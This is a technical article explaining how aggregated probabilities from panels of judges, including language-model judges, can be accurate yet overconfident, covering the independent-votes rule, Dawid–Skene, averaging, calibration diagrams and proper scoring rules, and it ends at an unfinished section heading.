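# Beta calibration of aggregated probabilities, and why accurate aggregates can be overconfident

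## Aggregated probabilities, accuracy and calibration

An aggregated probability, or aggregate, is a single probability that a rule computes from several judgments of the same yes-or-no question. The judgments may come from doctors reading the same scan, crowd workers labelling the same online comment, forecasters, or a panel of language models grading another model's answer. Beta calibration is a statistical correction for probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. Aggregates often need such a correction because a rule can pick the right answer about as often as possible and still produce probabilities that are far too close to 0 or 1.

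Suppose five judges check whether a chatbot's answer to a medical question is correct, and each has been right on 70% of past cases. Four say yes and one says no, which a common rule for combining votes turns into a 93% probability that the answer is correct. It is much harder to check whether 93% is the right probability than whether yes is the right verdict.

### Odds and log-odds

The 93% comes from a calculation with odds. An event with probability p has odds p/(1−p), so a probability of 70% corresponds to odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. Suppose yes and no were equally likely before anyone voted, and the judges err independently. Then each yes from a 70% judge multiplies the odds of yes by 2.33, and each no divides them by 2.33. The one no vote cancels one of the four yes votes, which leaves odds of 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33, or about 12.7 to 1. That is a probability of 12.7/13.7, or 93%.

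Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they turn this multiplication into addition. A probability of 70% has log-odds of 0.85, 30% has −0.85, and 50% has zero. Four votes of +0.85 and one of −0.85 add up to 2.54, which is 93% again. The log-odds scale also stretches differences between probabilities near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, so two probabilities that look almost the same as percentages can imply very different amounts of evidence.

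### Common ways to combine judgments

The simplest aggregate is the vote share, the fraction of judges who say yes. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) treats majority voting as a probability in this way. For the five judges, the vote share is 80%.

If the judges give probabilities instead of votes, one can average them. If the four who favour yes each say 70% and the dissenter says 30%, the average is 62%. One can also average the log-odds and convert back, which gives more weight to a judge who is nearly certain. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) compares the two methods and notes that log-odds averaging, unlike plain averaging, takes experts seriously when they assign a low probability. If one forecaster says 50% and another says 1%, the plain average is 25.5% and the log-odds average is about 9%.

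The rule behind the 93% is the independent-votes rule, which papers also call naive Bayes, log-odds weighting or the one-coin model. It weights each judge by the log-odds of that judge's accuracy, then adds the weights of the yes votes and subtracts those of the no votes. The rule needs these accuracies as inputs, usually estimated from cases with known answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) uses a version that allows for a short track record. In this version, a judge with 7 correct answers out of 10 gets a weight of ln(8/4) = 0.69, while a judge whose accuracy is known to be 70% would get 0.85. A judge who is right only 30% of the time is as useful under the independent-votes rule as one who is right 70% of the time, because the negative weight flips the vote.

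The true answers are often unavailable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied this problem in patient records, where several observers record the same facts with errors. Their method estimates the error rates and the true answers together. It can begin by treating the vote shares as provisional answers. It then estimates how often each judge agrees with those answers, recomputes the answers with more weight on the better judges, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The original model keeps a full table of errors for every judge, although many later users reduce it to one accuracy per judge. The method's only evidence of reliability is agreement. If it estimated an accuracy of 80% for each of the five judges when their true accuracy was 70%, the same four-to-one vote would produce a probability of 98%.

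So one panel, with one set of votes, can yield 62%, 80%, 93% or 98%.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

We can't tell from this single case which of the four numbers is best, because the chatbot's answer is either correct or it isn't. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an explanation of this point that the Met Office, the UK's weather service, used to give the public. A dry day does not refute an 80% chance of rain, but over a long run of days with an 80% forecast, one would expect rain on about 80% of them.

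An aggregate is calibrated if, for every value of s, a fraction s of the cases to which it gives probability s turn out to be true. In symbols, P(yes is true | aggregate = s) = s. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives a small example of ten cases, each with a probability of 70%, of which seven turn out right.

An aggregate is overconfident if its probabilities are more extreme than the observed frequencies. For example, cases given a probability of 93% might come true only 75% of the time, and cases given 7% might come true 25% of the time. An aggregate is underconfident if its probabilities are less extreme than the frequencies, as when cases given 60% come true 80% of the time. Both terms describe the aggregate's probabilities, not how sure the judges feel, so hesitant judges can produce a very overconfident aggregate.

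The standard way to look for either fault is a reliability diagram, which *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) traces to the meteorological statisticians Murphy and Winkler in 1977. The diagram groups cases into bins by stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Each bin is a point, with its average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its cases that came true on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated aggregate lie on the diagonal, apart from noise.

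Silva Filho and colleagues work through 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen were in the 40–49% bin, and it rained on eight of those occasions (53%), so the bin's point is above the diagonal. In the 20–29% bin, it rained slightly less often than forecast, so the point is just below the diagonal.

How over- and underconfidence appear on a calibration chart depends on what the horizontal axis shows. Some charts plot the probability of yes, from 0 to 100%. An overconfident aggregate then has points below the diagonal on the right half and above it on the left half, so the curve is flatter than the diagonal. Others plot the probability of the winning answer, which is never under 50% for a yes-or-no question. Points below the diagonal then mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. Singer and colleagues use the second kind of chart, averaged over 39 sets of human labels, and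 find that vote shares are underconfident while Dawid–Skene is overconfident.

A reliability diagram based on little data can mislead. With fifteen forecasts in a bin, chance alone moves the observed share by about 13 percentage points in either direction, so the 53% above is weak evidence. The choice of bins also matters. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three drastically different pictures. Their algorithm instead chooses the bins from the data, assuming only that the observed frequency should never fall as the stated probability rises. They also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecast would stray from it by chance. Where the curve leaves the band, chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap.

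### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the side given more than 50% is correct. It doesn't depend on how far the probability is above 50%. Probabilities of 51%, 62%, 80%, 93% and 98% that the chatbot's answer is correct all count as one correct case if it is, and as one error if it isn't.

A rule can therefore have perfect accuracy and poor calibration. An aggregate that gives 60% to every true statement and 40% to every false one always picks the right side, but it is badly underconfident. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of overconfidence. The study used a simplified Dawid–Skene model to combine nine small language models on 1,560 questions, most of them multiple-choice. The combination got 76.9% correct, against 63.0% for a majority vote and 75.0% for the best single model. But its average probability on the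 chosen answer was 99.1%, which implies an error rate below 1%, when the actual rate was about 23%.

Accuracy could not have revealed this, because of how their method counts repeated answers. Each model answered each question eight times, and by default the method counts the eight answers as eight pieces of evidence. With the models' reliabilities fixed, this multiplies every candidate's score by eight, which doesn't change the winning answer but can greatly change its probability. On a yes-or-no question, log-odds of 0.85 become 6.8, which raises the probability from 70% to 99.9%.

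### When the size of the number matters

Someone who needs a label for each of ten thousand comments, and will use the labels as they stand, only needs to know which answer each aggregate favors. The probabilities matter when a decision depends on how sure the aggregate is. The independent-votes rule would be overconfident if, for example, yes were true in only 75% of the cases where it gives 93%.

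A bettor who trusts the 93% will pay up to 93 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if yes is true, and will lose an average of 18 cents per ticket at that price. In *Machine learning for sports betting*, Walsh and Joshi (2024) trained models on several seasons of NBA basketball and placed simulated bets over one season at published odds. Choosing the model by its calibration gave an average return of +34.69%, and choosing it by accuracy gave −35.17%. One season of one sport is weak evidence for the size of the gap elsewhere, but its direction matches the ticket example.

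Overconfidence also leads to bad decisions when users act only above a threshold. If a false yes does four times as much harm as a false no, the best policy is to act on a yes only when its probability is above 4/(4+1) = 80%, as Silva Filho and colleagues explain. The stated probability of 93% is above this threshold but the actual 75% is below it, so the user acts when holding back would do less harm on average.

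A similar cut-off can decide which cases go to a person or to a better judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes an AI judge that searches the web when it is uncertain and, if it is still uncertain, abstains and flags the case for human review. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) let a cheap AI judge called JEV decide the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to OpenAI's GPT-6. On 1,610 comparisons, they passed on 31% of the cases, and the pair was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone for 41% of the fee.

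Referral of this kind can work without calibration, provided that wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence than right ones and someone sets the cut-off on cases with known answers, as Li, Miao and colleagues did. Calibration becomes necessary when people take "accept everything above 95%" to mean that at most one in twenty accepted verdicts will be wrong.

The probability may also be an input to a further calculation. Suppose an independent test of the chatbot's answer gives odds of 9 to 1 against it. Combining these with the stated 93%, or 12.7 to 1 in favour, gives odds of 12.7/9, or about 59% yes. Combining them with the actual 75%, or 3 to 1 in favour, gives 3/9, or 25% yes. Overconfidence that did not reduce accuracy in the first step has therefore reversed the answer in the second.

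### Correcting the number afterwards

A post-hoc correction adjusts an overconfident aggregate without changing the judges or the rule that combines their votes, whereas other responses look for better judges or a better rule. It converts the raw probability into a corrected one using a calibration map, which is a function fitted on cases with known answers. In the running example, the map would turn every 93% into 75%.

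The simplest map, temperature scaling, divides all log-odds by one constant. Dividing by 2.3 takes 2.54 down to 1.1, which is 75%. Division by a positive number never moves log-odds across zero, so every case stays on its side of 50% and accuracy doesn't change. Beta calibration has three adjustable numbers, so it can treat confident yeses and confident noes differently, and it can also move a few cases near the middle from one side to the other. Once either method has calibrated the probabilities well, a user can respond to a change in the consequences of errors by moving the decision threshold without refitting, as Silva Filho and colleagues point out.

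A calibration map cannot distinguish between two cases with the same raw number. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a measure of disagreement based on votes is zero for every unanimous panel, including those that are wrong. No function of that measure can identify the wrong ones. A map fitted to past cases can still correct for how often unanimous panels are wrong by lowering the probability for all of them by the same amount.

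## Theory: why combining judgments distorts confidence

When judges who are each right 70% of the time vote four to one, the independent-votes rule gives the majority answer a probability of 93%. This follows from Bayes' theorem and a few assumptions about the judges, and the aggregate is calibrated if those assumptions hold. When judges share their errors, however, the rule gives probabilities that are much too extreme, often without changing any verdict. Averages tend not to be extreme enough.

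### Deriving the independent-votes rule

Bayes' theorem has a simple form for odds. The odds of yes after seeing the votes equal the odds before seeing them, times a likelihood ratio:

odds(yes | votes) = odds(yes) × P(votes | yes) / P(votes | no)

The ratio compares how often this pattern of votes occurs when yes is true with how often it occurs when no is true. Five judges can produce 32 patterns and twenty judges more than a million, so measuring the ratio for every pattern soon becomes impractical. The rule therefore assumes that the judges err independently given the true answer. The probability of a pattern is then the product of the probabilities of the individual votes, so the ratio is a product of one factor per judge.

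A judge who is right 70% of the time votes yes with probability 0.7 if yes is true and 0.3 if it is false, so a yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) applies the same reasoning to naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the attributes of a case (the words in an email, say) as if they were independent judges.

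Independence given the truth means that one judge's mistake on a case makes another judge's mistake on the same case neither more nor less likely. The votes can still be related. For example, two independent judges who are each right 70% of the time agree in 58% of cases, because both are right in 49% and both are wrong in 9%.

The 93% is also right only if half of all the chatbot's answers are correct. If only 20% are, the starting odds are 1 to 4, and the same four-to-one vote gives odds of 12.7 to 4, or a probability of about 76%.

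Summarizing each judge with a single accuracy can also mislead. Suppose half the answers are correct, and a lenient judge says yes to 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the incorrect ones. This judge is right 70% of the time, but a yes should multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, while a no should divide them by 0.5/0.1 = 5. Using the judge's overall accuracy gives a factor of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for both, which overweights yes votes and underweights no votes. Dawid and Skene's full table of errors avoids this by giving each judge separate error rates for correct and incorrect answers.

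### The rule is calibrated when its assumptions hold

Suppose five independent judges, each right 70% of the time, look at 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 incorrect ones. The chance of exactly four yes votes is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360 for a correct answer and 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.028 for an incorrect one. So we expect about 388 answers to get a four-to-one yes vote, of which 360, or 93%, are correct. For unanimous yes votes, the expected counts are 168 correct and 2.4 incorrect, which gives 98.6%. Both percentages are exactly what the rule computes.

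This works for any number of judges. Under its assumptions, the rule computes the actual probability of yes given the exact votes. If it gives a vote pattern probability s, the answer is yes in a fraction s of the cases with that pattern. The same fraction therefore holds across all the patterns given probability s, which is the definition of calibration. Singer and colleagues prove this for the Bayesian vote, which *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) defines as the rule that picks the label with the highest probability given the observed votes. The guarantee applies to that probability, and a different rule can pick the same labels but give them badly calibrated probabilities.

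Singer and colleagues also point out, more generally, that an aggregate is calibrated if it equals the actual probability of yes given some summary of the votes, such as the number of yes votes. This holds whether or not the judges are independent. Such an aggregate may still be uninformative. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, describe a population in which half the cases have a 90% chance of being positive and the other half a 10% chance. A forecast of 50% for every case is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the two groups.

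### Five judges, one opinion

Now suppose that one of the five judges forms an opinion that is right 70% of the time, and the other four repeat it. The panel is always unanimous, so the independent-votes rule raises the odds of 7/3 to the fifth power, which gives 69 to 1, or 98.6%. But the panel contains only one opinion, so its verdict is right 70% of the time.

The copying does not affect accuracy, because the panel's verdict is the original judge's. The stated error rate is 1.4%, but the actual rate is 30%, about 21 times as high. Five more copies would raise the stated probability to 99.98%, while the actual probability would stay at 70%.

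Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, work out the general case, with k copies of one calibrated probability x. A naive Bayes classifier that takes the copies for independent evidence outputs

s = xᵏ / (xᵏ + (1−x)ᵏ)

and the odds of s are the odds of x raised to the power k. On the log-odds scale the error is a plain multiplication by k, so dividing by k undoes it. With five copies, an opinion held at 55% becomes 73%, 60% becomes 88%, and 90% becomes 99.998%. Only 50% stays put. Kull and colleagues note that boosting, a method that adds up many weak classifiers, may overweight evidence in a similar way.

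If the same five copies each report 70% instead of a bare yes, averaging either their probabilities or their log-odds gives 70%, which is exactly right. The vote share is 100%, which is even more overconfident than the 98.6%.

### Judges who copy some of the time

Real panels usually fall somewhere between full copying and full independence. Suppose that, with probability one half, all five judges copy a single vote, and otherwise they vote independently. Each vote is still right 70% of the time.

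In 1,000 copying cases, the panel is always unanimous, and it is right 700 times and wrong 300 times. In 1,000 independent cases, all five judges are right with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168 and all five are wrong with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.002, which adds about 168 right and 2 wrong unanimous verdicts. About 74% of the unanimous verdicts are right (868 of 1,170), but the rule gives each one a 98.6% probability of being right.

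Copying never produces a dissenter, so split votes come only from the independent cases. A three-to-two vote is right 70% of the time and a four-to-one vote 93% of the time, both matching the rule's computed values. A unanimous vote is right only 74% of the time, so reliability is not monotone in the size of the majority. A four-to-one vote is more reliable than a unanimous one because the dissent shows that the judges decided independently.

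Very little copying can produce this reversal. If all five judges copy the same vote in about 4% of cases, a unanimous verdict is already no more reliable than a four-to-one verdict. A correction that preserves the order of the aggregates can lower the confidence assigned to both verdicts, but it cannot rank the four-to-one verdict above the unanimous one.

The reversal depends on the kind of copying, though. Suppose instead that the judges all know a common opinion on each case, perhaps from a textbook, and that this opinion is right 70% of the time. Each judge separately adopts it with probability 0.5 and otherwise votes independently. When the common opinion is right, each judge is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. When it is wrong, that probability is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Averaging over these two situations gives the last column of the table.

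| Vote | Independent-votes rule | Actual, if all five copy one vote in half the cases | Actual, if each judge adopts a common opinion half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 98.6% | 74% | 90% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 93% | 75% |
| 3–2 | 70% | 70% | 56% |

With a common opinion, reliability rises with the size of the majority, but the rule is overconfident at every size. A four-to-one verdict is right 75% of the time, but the rule gives it a 93% probability, the same gap as in the earlier betting ticket example. Judges on both panels have the same individual accuracy, so the panels can be distinguished only by how often their judges are wrong together.

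Copying does further damage if the accuracies are also estimated from agreement, as in the Dawid–Skene method. In the panel that copies in half the cases, two judges agree 79% of the time. Independent judges would agree that often only if each were right about 88% of the time, so a method that assumes independence will tend to overestimate the judges' accuracy. If it uses 88% instead of 70%, a four-to-one vote gives a probability of 99.8%. If the judges always copy, they agree perfectly, and the best-fitting estimate is 100% accuracy for every judge. Dependence then inflates confidence twice, because each vote gets too much weight and the weights are added as if the votes were independent.

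### Averaging errs the other way

Averaging suits judges who repeat one another but fails when they have separate evidence. Suppose an event happens half the time, and two forecasters each say either 80% or 20%. Both are calibrated, and their errors are independent given the outcome. If both say 80%, the average is 80%, but the correct probability is 94%. Both say 80% with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 when the event is going to happen and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 when it is not, so the odds that it will happen are 16 to 1.

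If the second forecaster had copied the first, the right answer would be 80%. The two reported numbers are the same in both situations, so no formula that uses only those numbers can be right in both. The formula must also account for how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, which can be supplied as an input or estimated from past cases.

Combining forecasts correctly also requires the base rate, or how often the event happens in general. If the event happens 80% of the time, two independent forecasts of 80% add no evidence, and the right answer is still 80%. The general formula multiplies the forecasters' odds and divides by the base-rate odds once for every forecaster after the first. In this example, the combined odds are 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, or 80%.

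The failure of averaging in this example is general. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that averaging two or more distinct calibrated forecasts, with any positive weights, always produces an uncalibrated forecast. Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, extended the result from yes-or-no events to forecasts of quantities such as temperature, where the averaged forecast tends to be too spread out. They credit Hora (2004) with an earlier result for such forecasts.

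For yes-or-no events, there is a short proof. Let p and q be two calibrated forecasts, m their average, and Y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

1. Because p is calibrated, the long-run average of Y·p equals the long-run average of p². The same holds for q.
2. So the long-run average of Y·m is half the sum of the averages of p² and q².
3. If m were calibrated too, the long-run average of Y·m would equal that of m².
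4. But m² is smaller than (p² + q²)/2 whenever p and q differ. So m can be calibrated only if the two forecasts are always the same.

The inequality also implies that a straight line fitted to outcomes against m has a slope above 1. High averages therefore tend to be too low and low averages too high, which is underconfidence.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a small example in which two scores are each either 25% or 75%, and the four combinations are equally common. The event never happens if both scores are 25%, happens half the time if they differ, and always happens if both are 75%. Each score is calibrated. For example, when the first score is 25%, the event happens in none of the cases where the second is also 25% and in half of the others, or 25% overall. The average of the two scores is not calibrated, because the event never happens when the average is 25% and always happens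 when it is 75%.

They also prove a condition under which an aggregate is calibrated. Suppose the probability of the event, given all the individual scores, depends on them only through the aggregate s, so that it can be written as φ(s). The aggregate is then calibrated exactly when φ(s) = s for every value that occurs. In the example, knowing the average is as good as knowing both scores, but the average isn't calibrated, because φ(25%) is 0%, φ(50%) is 50% and φ(75%) is 100%. Replacing each average s with φ(s) would fix this completely. In other cases averaging loses information, and a correction applied afterwards can't restore it.

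The same example shows that the independent-votes rule can also be underconfident. For two scores of 75%, it gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, although the event is certain. The two scores are never both on the wrong side of 50%, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between independent judges.

Gneiting and Ranjan consider forecasters who each see a different part of the evidence. Let x and y be unrelated quantities, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the probability of the event be Φ(x + y), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of that bell curve. A forecaster who sees only x should say Φ(x/√2). If x and y both equal 1, each forecaster says 76%, while someone who saw both quantities would say Φ(2), or 98%. The average is 76%, and the independent-votes rule gives 91%. So forecasters can have entirely separate information without their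 errors being independent given the outcome.

Gneiting and Ranjan describe pooling the underlying information as the ideal strategy, but say it is usually impossible because experts cannot or may not share everything their opinions rest on. A combination of forecasts can therefore use only the probabilities the experts report.

Averaging is still a reasonable choice when the individual forecasters are overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, makes this point and again credits Hora. Suppose two independent forecasters always say 90% or 10% and are right only 70% of the time. When they agree, which happens in 58% of cases, they are right 84% of the time. Their average is still 90% or 10%, but it is off by 6 points, compared with 20 for either forecaster alone. When they disagree, the average is 50%, which is correct. Averaging adds underconfidence,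 which partly cancels the individual overconfidence.

### Vote shares in a large crowd

Adding more judges does not remove the problem for the vote share. Suppose 1,000 independent judges, each right 70% of the time, vote on whether a chatbot's answer is correct. If it is correct, about 70% of them will say yes, and the share will rarely fall outside 67–73%. If it is incorrect, about 30% will say yes. A vote share of 70% is therefore practically conclusive evidence that the answer is correct, but reading it as a probability implies a 30% chance that the answer is incorrect.

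Singer and colleagues prove this for crowds that grow without limit. Their theorem covers weighted vote shares when the judges are independent given the truth, no small group of judges keeps a large part of the total weight, and the share converges to a different fixed value for each true answer. The calibration error then goes to zero if and only if the judges' weighted average accuracy goes to 100% for every true answer. For a yes-or-no question, the weighted share of yes votes has to approach 100% when the answer is yes and 0% when it is no.

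The theorem still holds when judges are weighted sensibly. Singer and colleagues show that it also applies to Wawa, which gives more weight to judges who often agree with the majority. Such weights may raise the share from 70% to 75%, but that is far from the near-certainty a large independent crowd justifies.

They also derive the corollary that if the majority's error rate does not go to zero, the vote share is not calibrated in the limit. For example, if 90% of a crowd's judges say yes to correct answers and 60% say yes to incorrect ones, the majority always says yes and is wrong about every incorrect answer. The vote share is 90% for correct answers and 60% for incorrect ones, but the right probabilities are 100% and 0%. The converse does not hold, since in the crowd of 70% judges the majority is almost never wrong and the vote share is still miscalibrated.

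The theorem assumes that judgments are independent given the truth, which Singer and colleagues list among its limitations. Without independence, a vote share can be calibrated even when the crowd is often wrong. Suppose questions differ in ambiguity, and that among questions to which a fraction q of all judges would say yes, the correct answer is yes for exactly a fraction q. A large crowd's vote share then matches the frequency of yes at every value. The judges share their errors here, because a misleading question misleads most of them at once. Five copies of one opinion also share their errors, but their vote share of 100% was overconfident. The direction of the miscalibration therefore depends on how the judges' errors are related, and the underconfidence that Singer and colleagues measured in human crowds is what one would expect where the errors are largely separate.

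The vote share of a small panel of independent judges can be underconfident or overconfident. For example, with five judges, a 3–2 vote gives a share of 60% when the correct probability is 70%, and a 4–1 vote gives 80% when the correct probability is 93%, but a unanimous vote gives 100% when it should give 98.6%. A share of 100% is always overconfident unless unanimous panels never err.

### Good verdicts from poor probabilities

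Machine-learning researchers saw this combination of accuracy and overconfidence in naive Bayes in the 1990s. The classifier performed well on many problems where its independence assumption was clearly false. Domingos and Pazzani (1996) explained in *Beyond Independence* that the classifier can choose the correct class even if its probability estimates contain large errors.

Their 1997 paper gives a two-class example in which the true probability of the positive class is 51% and naive Bayes estimates 99%. The estimate is far off, but it is also above 50%, so the classifier makes the best possible choice.

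Domingos and Pazzani also tested the classifier on 28 data sets, many of which had strong dependence between attributes. It was more accurate than C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, on 19 of them and less accurate on the other 9. The average amount of dependence explained at most 4% of the variation in the classifier's advantage over any of the three programs they compared it with.

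Counting the same evidence twice can still lead to the wrong choice of class. In another of their examples, one piece of evidence gives the positive class a probability of p and an independent piece gives it q, with the two classes equally common. Naive Bayes receives the first piece twice. The best choice is positive if q is above 1 − p, but naive Bayes chooses positive if q is above (1−p)² / (p² + (1−p)²). For p = 70%, the two thresholds are 30% and about 16%. If q is 20%, the correct probability of the positive class is 37%, but naive Bayes gives 58% and picks the wrong class. The two rules disagree on about a tenth of all possible pairs of p and q.

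The equivalent for a panel is a group of judges who repeat one vote. Suppose three of five judges repeat a single yes, and the other two independently say no. The independent-votes rule counts three votes against two and gives 70% for yes. The correct count is one yes against two noes, which gives 30%. If all five judges copy one another, or all depend on one another to the same degree, the verdict is still the majority's, so overconfidence doesn't reduce accuracy.

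Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, explain that naive Bayes scores tend to be too extreme, close to 0 or 1, because attributes tend to be positively correlated. They add that the classifier usually ranks cases well, so a case with a higher score is more likely to be positive. But they needed more than a ranking to decide which past donors to a charity were worth a letter costing $0.68.

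These two properties, a good ranking and extreme probabilities, also make it worthwhile to correct the aggregate afterward. If the ranking were poor, rescaling the probabilities would help little.

### Rules, assumptions and errors

The table lists, for each common rule, a situation in which its probabilities are right and the error to expect in other situations. The table assumes that the base rate in the calculation is correct.

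| Rule | Calibrated if | Typical error otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Judges are independent and the crowd is large and nearly always right | Underconfident in a large independent crowd; overconfident if judges copy one another |
| Average of probabilities | All forecasters repeat one calibrated opinion | Underconfident if calibrated forecasters differ; can be overconfident if each forecaster is |
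| Average of log-odds | All forecasters repeat one calibrated opinion | Underconfident if forecasters have independent evidence |
| Independent-votes rule | Accuracies are correct and errors are independent given the truth | Overconfident if judges share errors; underconfident if their errors tend to offset each other |
| Dawid–Skene | Errors are independent given the truth and there are enough votes to estimate them | Overconfident if judges share errors, because agreement also inflates the estimated accuracies |

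## What log loss, Brier score and calibration error show that accuracy does not

The panel of five judges who all repeat one opinion is 70% accurate whether its stated probability is 98.6%, as calculated by the independent-votes rule, or a corrected 70%. Log loss, the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) differ between the two cases because they depend on how large the stated probability is. Lower is better for all three.

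### The three formulas

For case i of n, let pᵢ be the stated probability of yes, and let yᵢ be 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no.

Log loss = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1−yᵢ) ln(1−pᵢ)]

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) |ȳₘ − p̄ₘ|

One of the two terms in the log loss is always zero, so each case adds the negative logarithm of the probability the aggregate gave to the actual outcome. If the aggregate probability of yes is 80% and the answer is yes, the case adds 0.22 to the log loss and 0.04 to the Brier score. If the answer is no, it adds 1.61 to the log loss and 0.64 to the Brier score.

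Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the bins of a reliability diagram. It measures the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the fraction of cases where yes is true, then averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. In an example with 30 cases and five bins, Silva Filho and colleagues get an ECE of 0.187. More than half of that comes from one bin of seven cases, where the average stated probability was 77% but yes was true in only 29% of cases. The largest gap in any bin, here 0.48, is called the maximum calibration error. It can depend on a single case if one bin is nearly empty.

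Some papers compute log loss with base-2 logarithms, which gives a value in bits, 1.44 times as large as with natural logarithms. Brier's original 1950 definition, which Silva Filho and colleagues follow, adds the squared errors for yes and for no, so it gives twice the value of the formula above.

### Scoring the five copies

The panel's verdict is right in 70% of cases. The aggregate assigned a probability of 0.98575 to the actual outcome in those cases and 0.01425 in the other 30%.

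- Log loss: 0.7 × 0.0144 + 0.3 × 4.2508 = 0.010 + 1.275 = 1.285
- Brier score: 0.7 × 0.01425² + 0.3 × 0.98575² = 0.0001 + 0.2915 = 0.292
- ECE: yes verdicts have a stated probability of 98.6% and come true 70% of the time, while no verdicts have 1.4% and 30%. Both gaps are 0.286, so the ECE is 0.286.

A correction turns 98.6% into 70% and 1.4% into 30%. The log loss is then 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611, the Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.210, and the ECE is zero.

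| Aggregate | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent-votes rule (98.6% or 1.4%) | 70% | 1.285 | 0.292 | 0.286 |
| After correction (70% or 30%) | 70% | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0 |
| Vote share (100% or 0%) | 70% | infinite | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Always 50% | no verdict | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0 |

The independent-votes rule has a worse log loss and Brier score than an aggregate that always gives 50% (last row), even though its verdicts are much more accurate than a coin flip. Almost all of its log loss comes from the 30% of cases in which its verdict was wrong and its probability was close to 0 or 1.

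### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose an event happens with probability q and a forecaster states p. The expected Brier score is

q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = (p−q)² + q(1−q)

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q and states p. Their expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q because the second term doesn't depend on p. Their expected log loss, −q ln p − (1−q) ln(1−p), is also smallest at p = q, the only point where its derivative with respect to p is zero. So a forecaster who wants a low score can do no better than to state the probability they believe. Scores with this property are called proper, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse.

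Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper, such as the distance |p − y|. With q = 70%, a forecaster who reports 70% expects a distance of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but one who reports 100% expects only 0.30. Minimizing this score would train an aggregate to be overconfident. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% have the same expected accuracy whenever yes is the more likely answer.

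### How the two scores treat confident misses

A wrong forecast made with 90% confidence adds 2.30 to the log loss, one made with 99% adds 4.61, and one made with 99.9% adds 6.91. Each additional nine in the confidence adds another 2.30, so the penalty has no upper limit. The corresponding Brier penalties are 0.81, 0.980 and 0.998, and they cannot exceed 1.

When panel members copy one another, log loss penalizes the added copies much more than the Brier score does. Going from five copies of the 70% opinion to ten nearly doubles the log loss, from 1.285 to 2.54, and each further copy adds about 0.25. The Brier score rises only from 0.292 to 0.300, so it is almost the same for a panel of five copies as for a panel of a thousand.

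A single wrong forecast made with 100% confidence makes the log loss infinite. Even five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time are occasionally all wrong, so the log loss of their vote share is infinite in the long run. An analyst can avoid this by replacing 0 and 1 with values such as 0.001 and 0.999, but the log loss then depends on the values chosen. For the vote share of the five copies, the log loss is 2.07 with an upper limit of 0.999 and 2.76 with an upper limit of 0.9999.

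Log loss and the Brier score differ in how they weight decision thresholds. Someone who acts only on probabilities above a threshold c, like the user in the earlier example who needs 80%, cares about errors that put a case on the wrong side of c. Every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of the losses from such errors across thresholds. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) uses a family of scores with weights c^(α−1)(1−c)^(β−1). The Brier score has α = β = 1, which weights every threshold equally. Log loss is the limit at α = β = 0, with weights 1/(c(1−c)), so a threshold of 99% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. Log loss is the better choice if users will rely on probabilities near 0 or 1, and the Brier score is better if a few extreme cases, perhaps with wrong labels, should not dominate the result.

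### What a calibration map can remove

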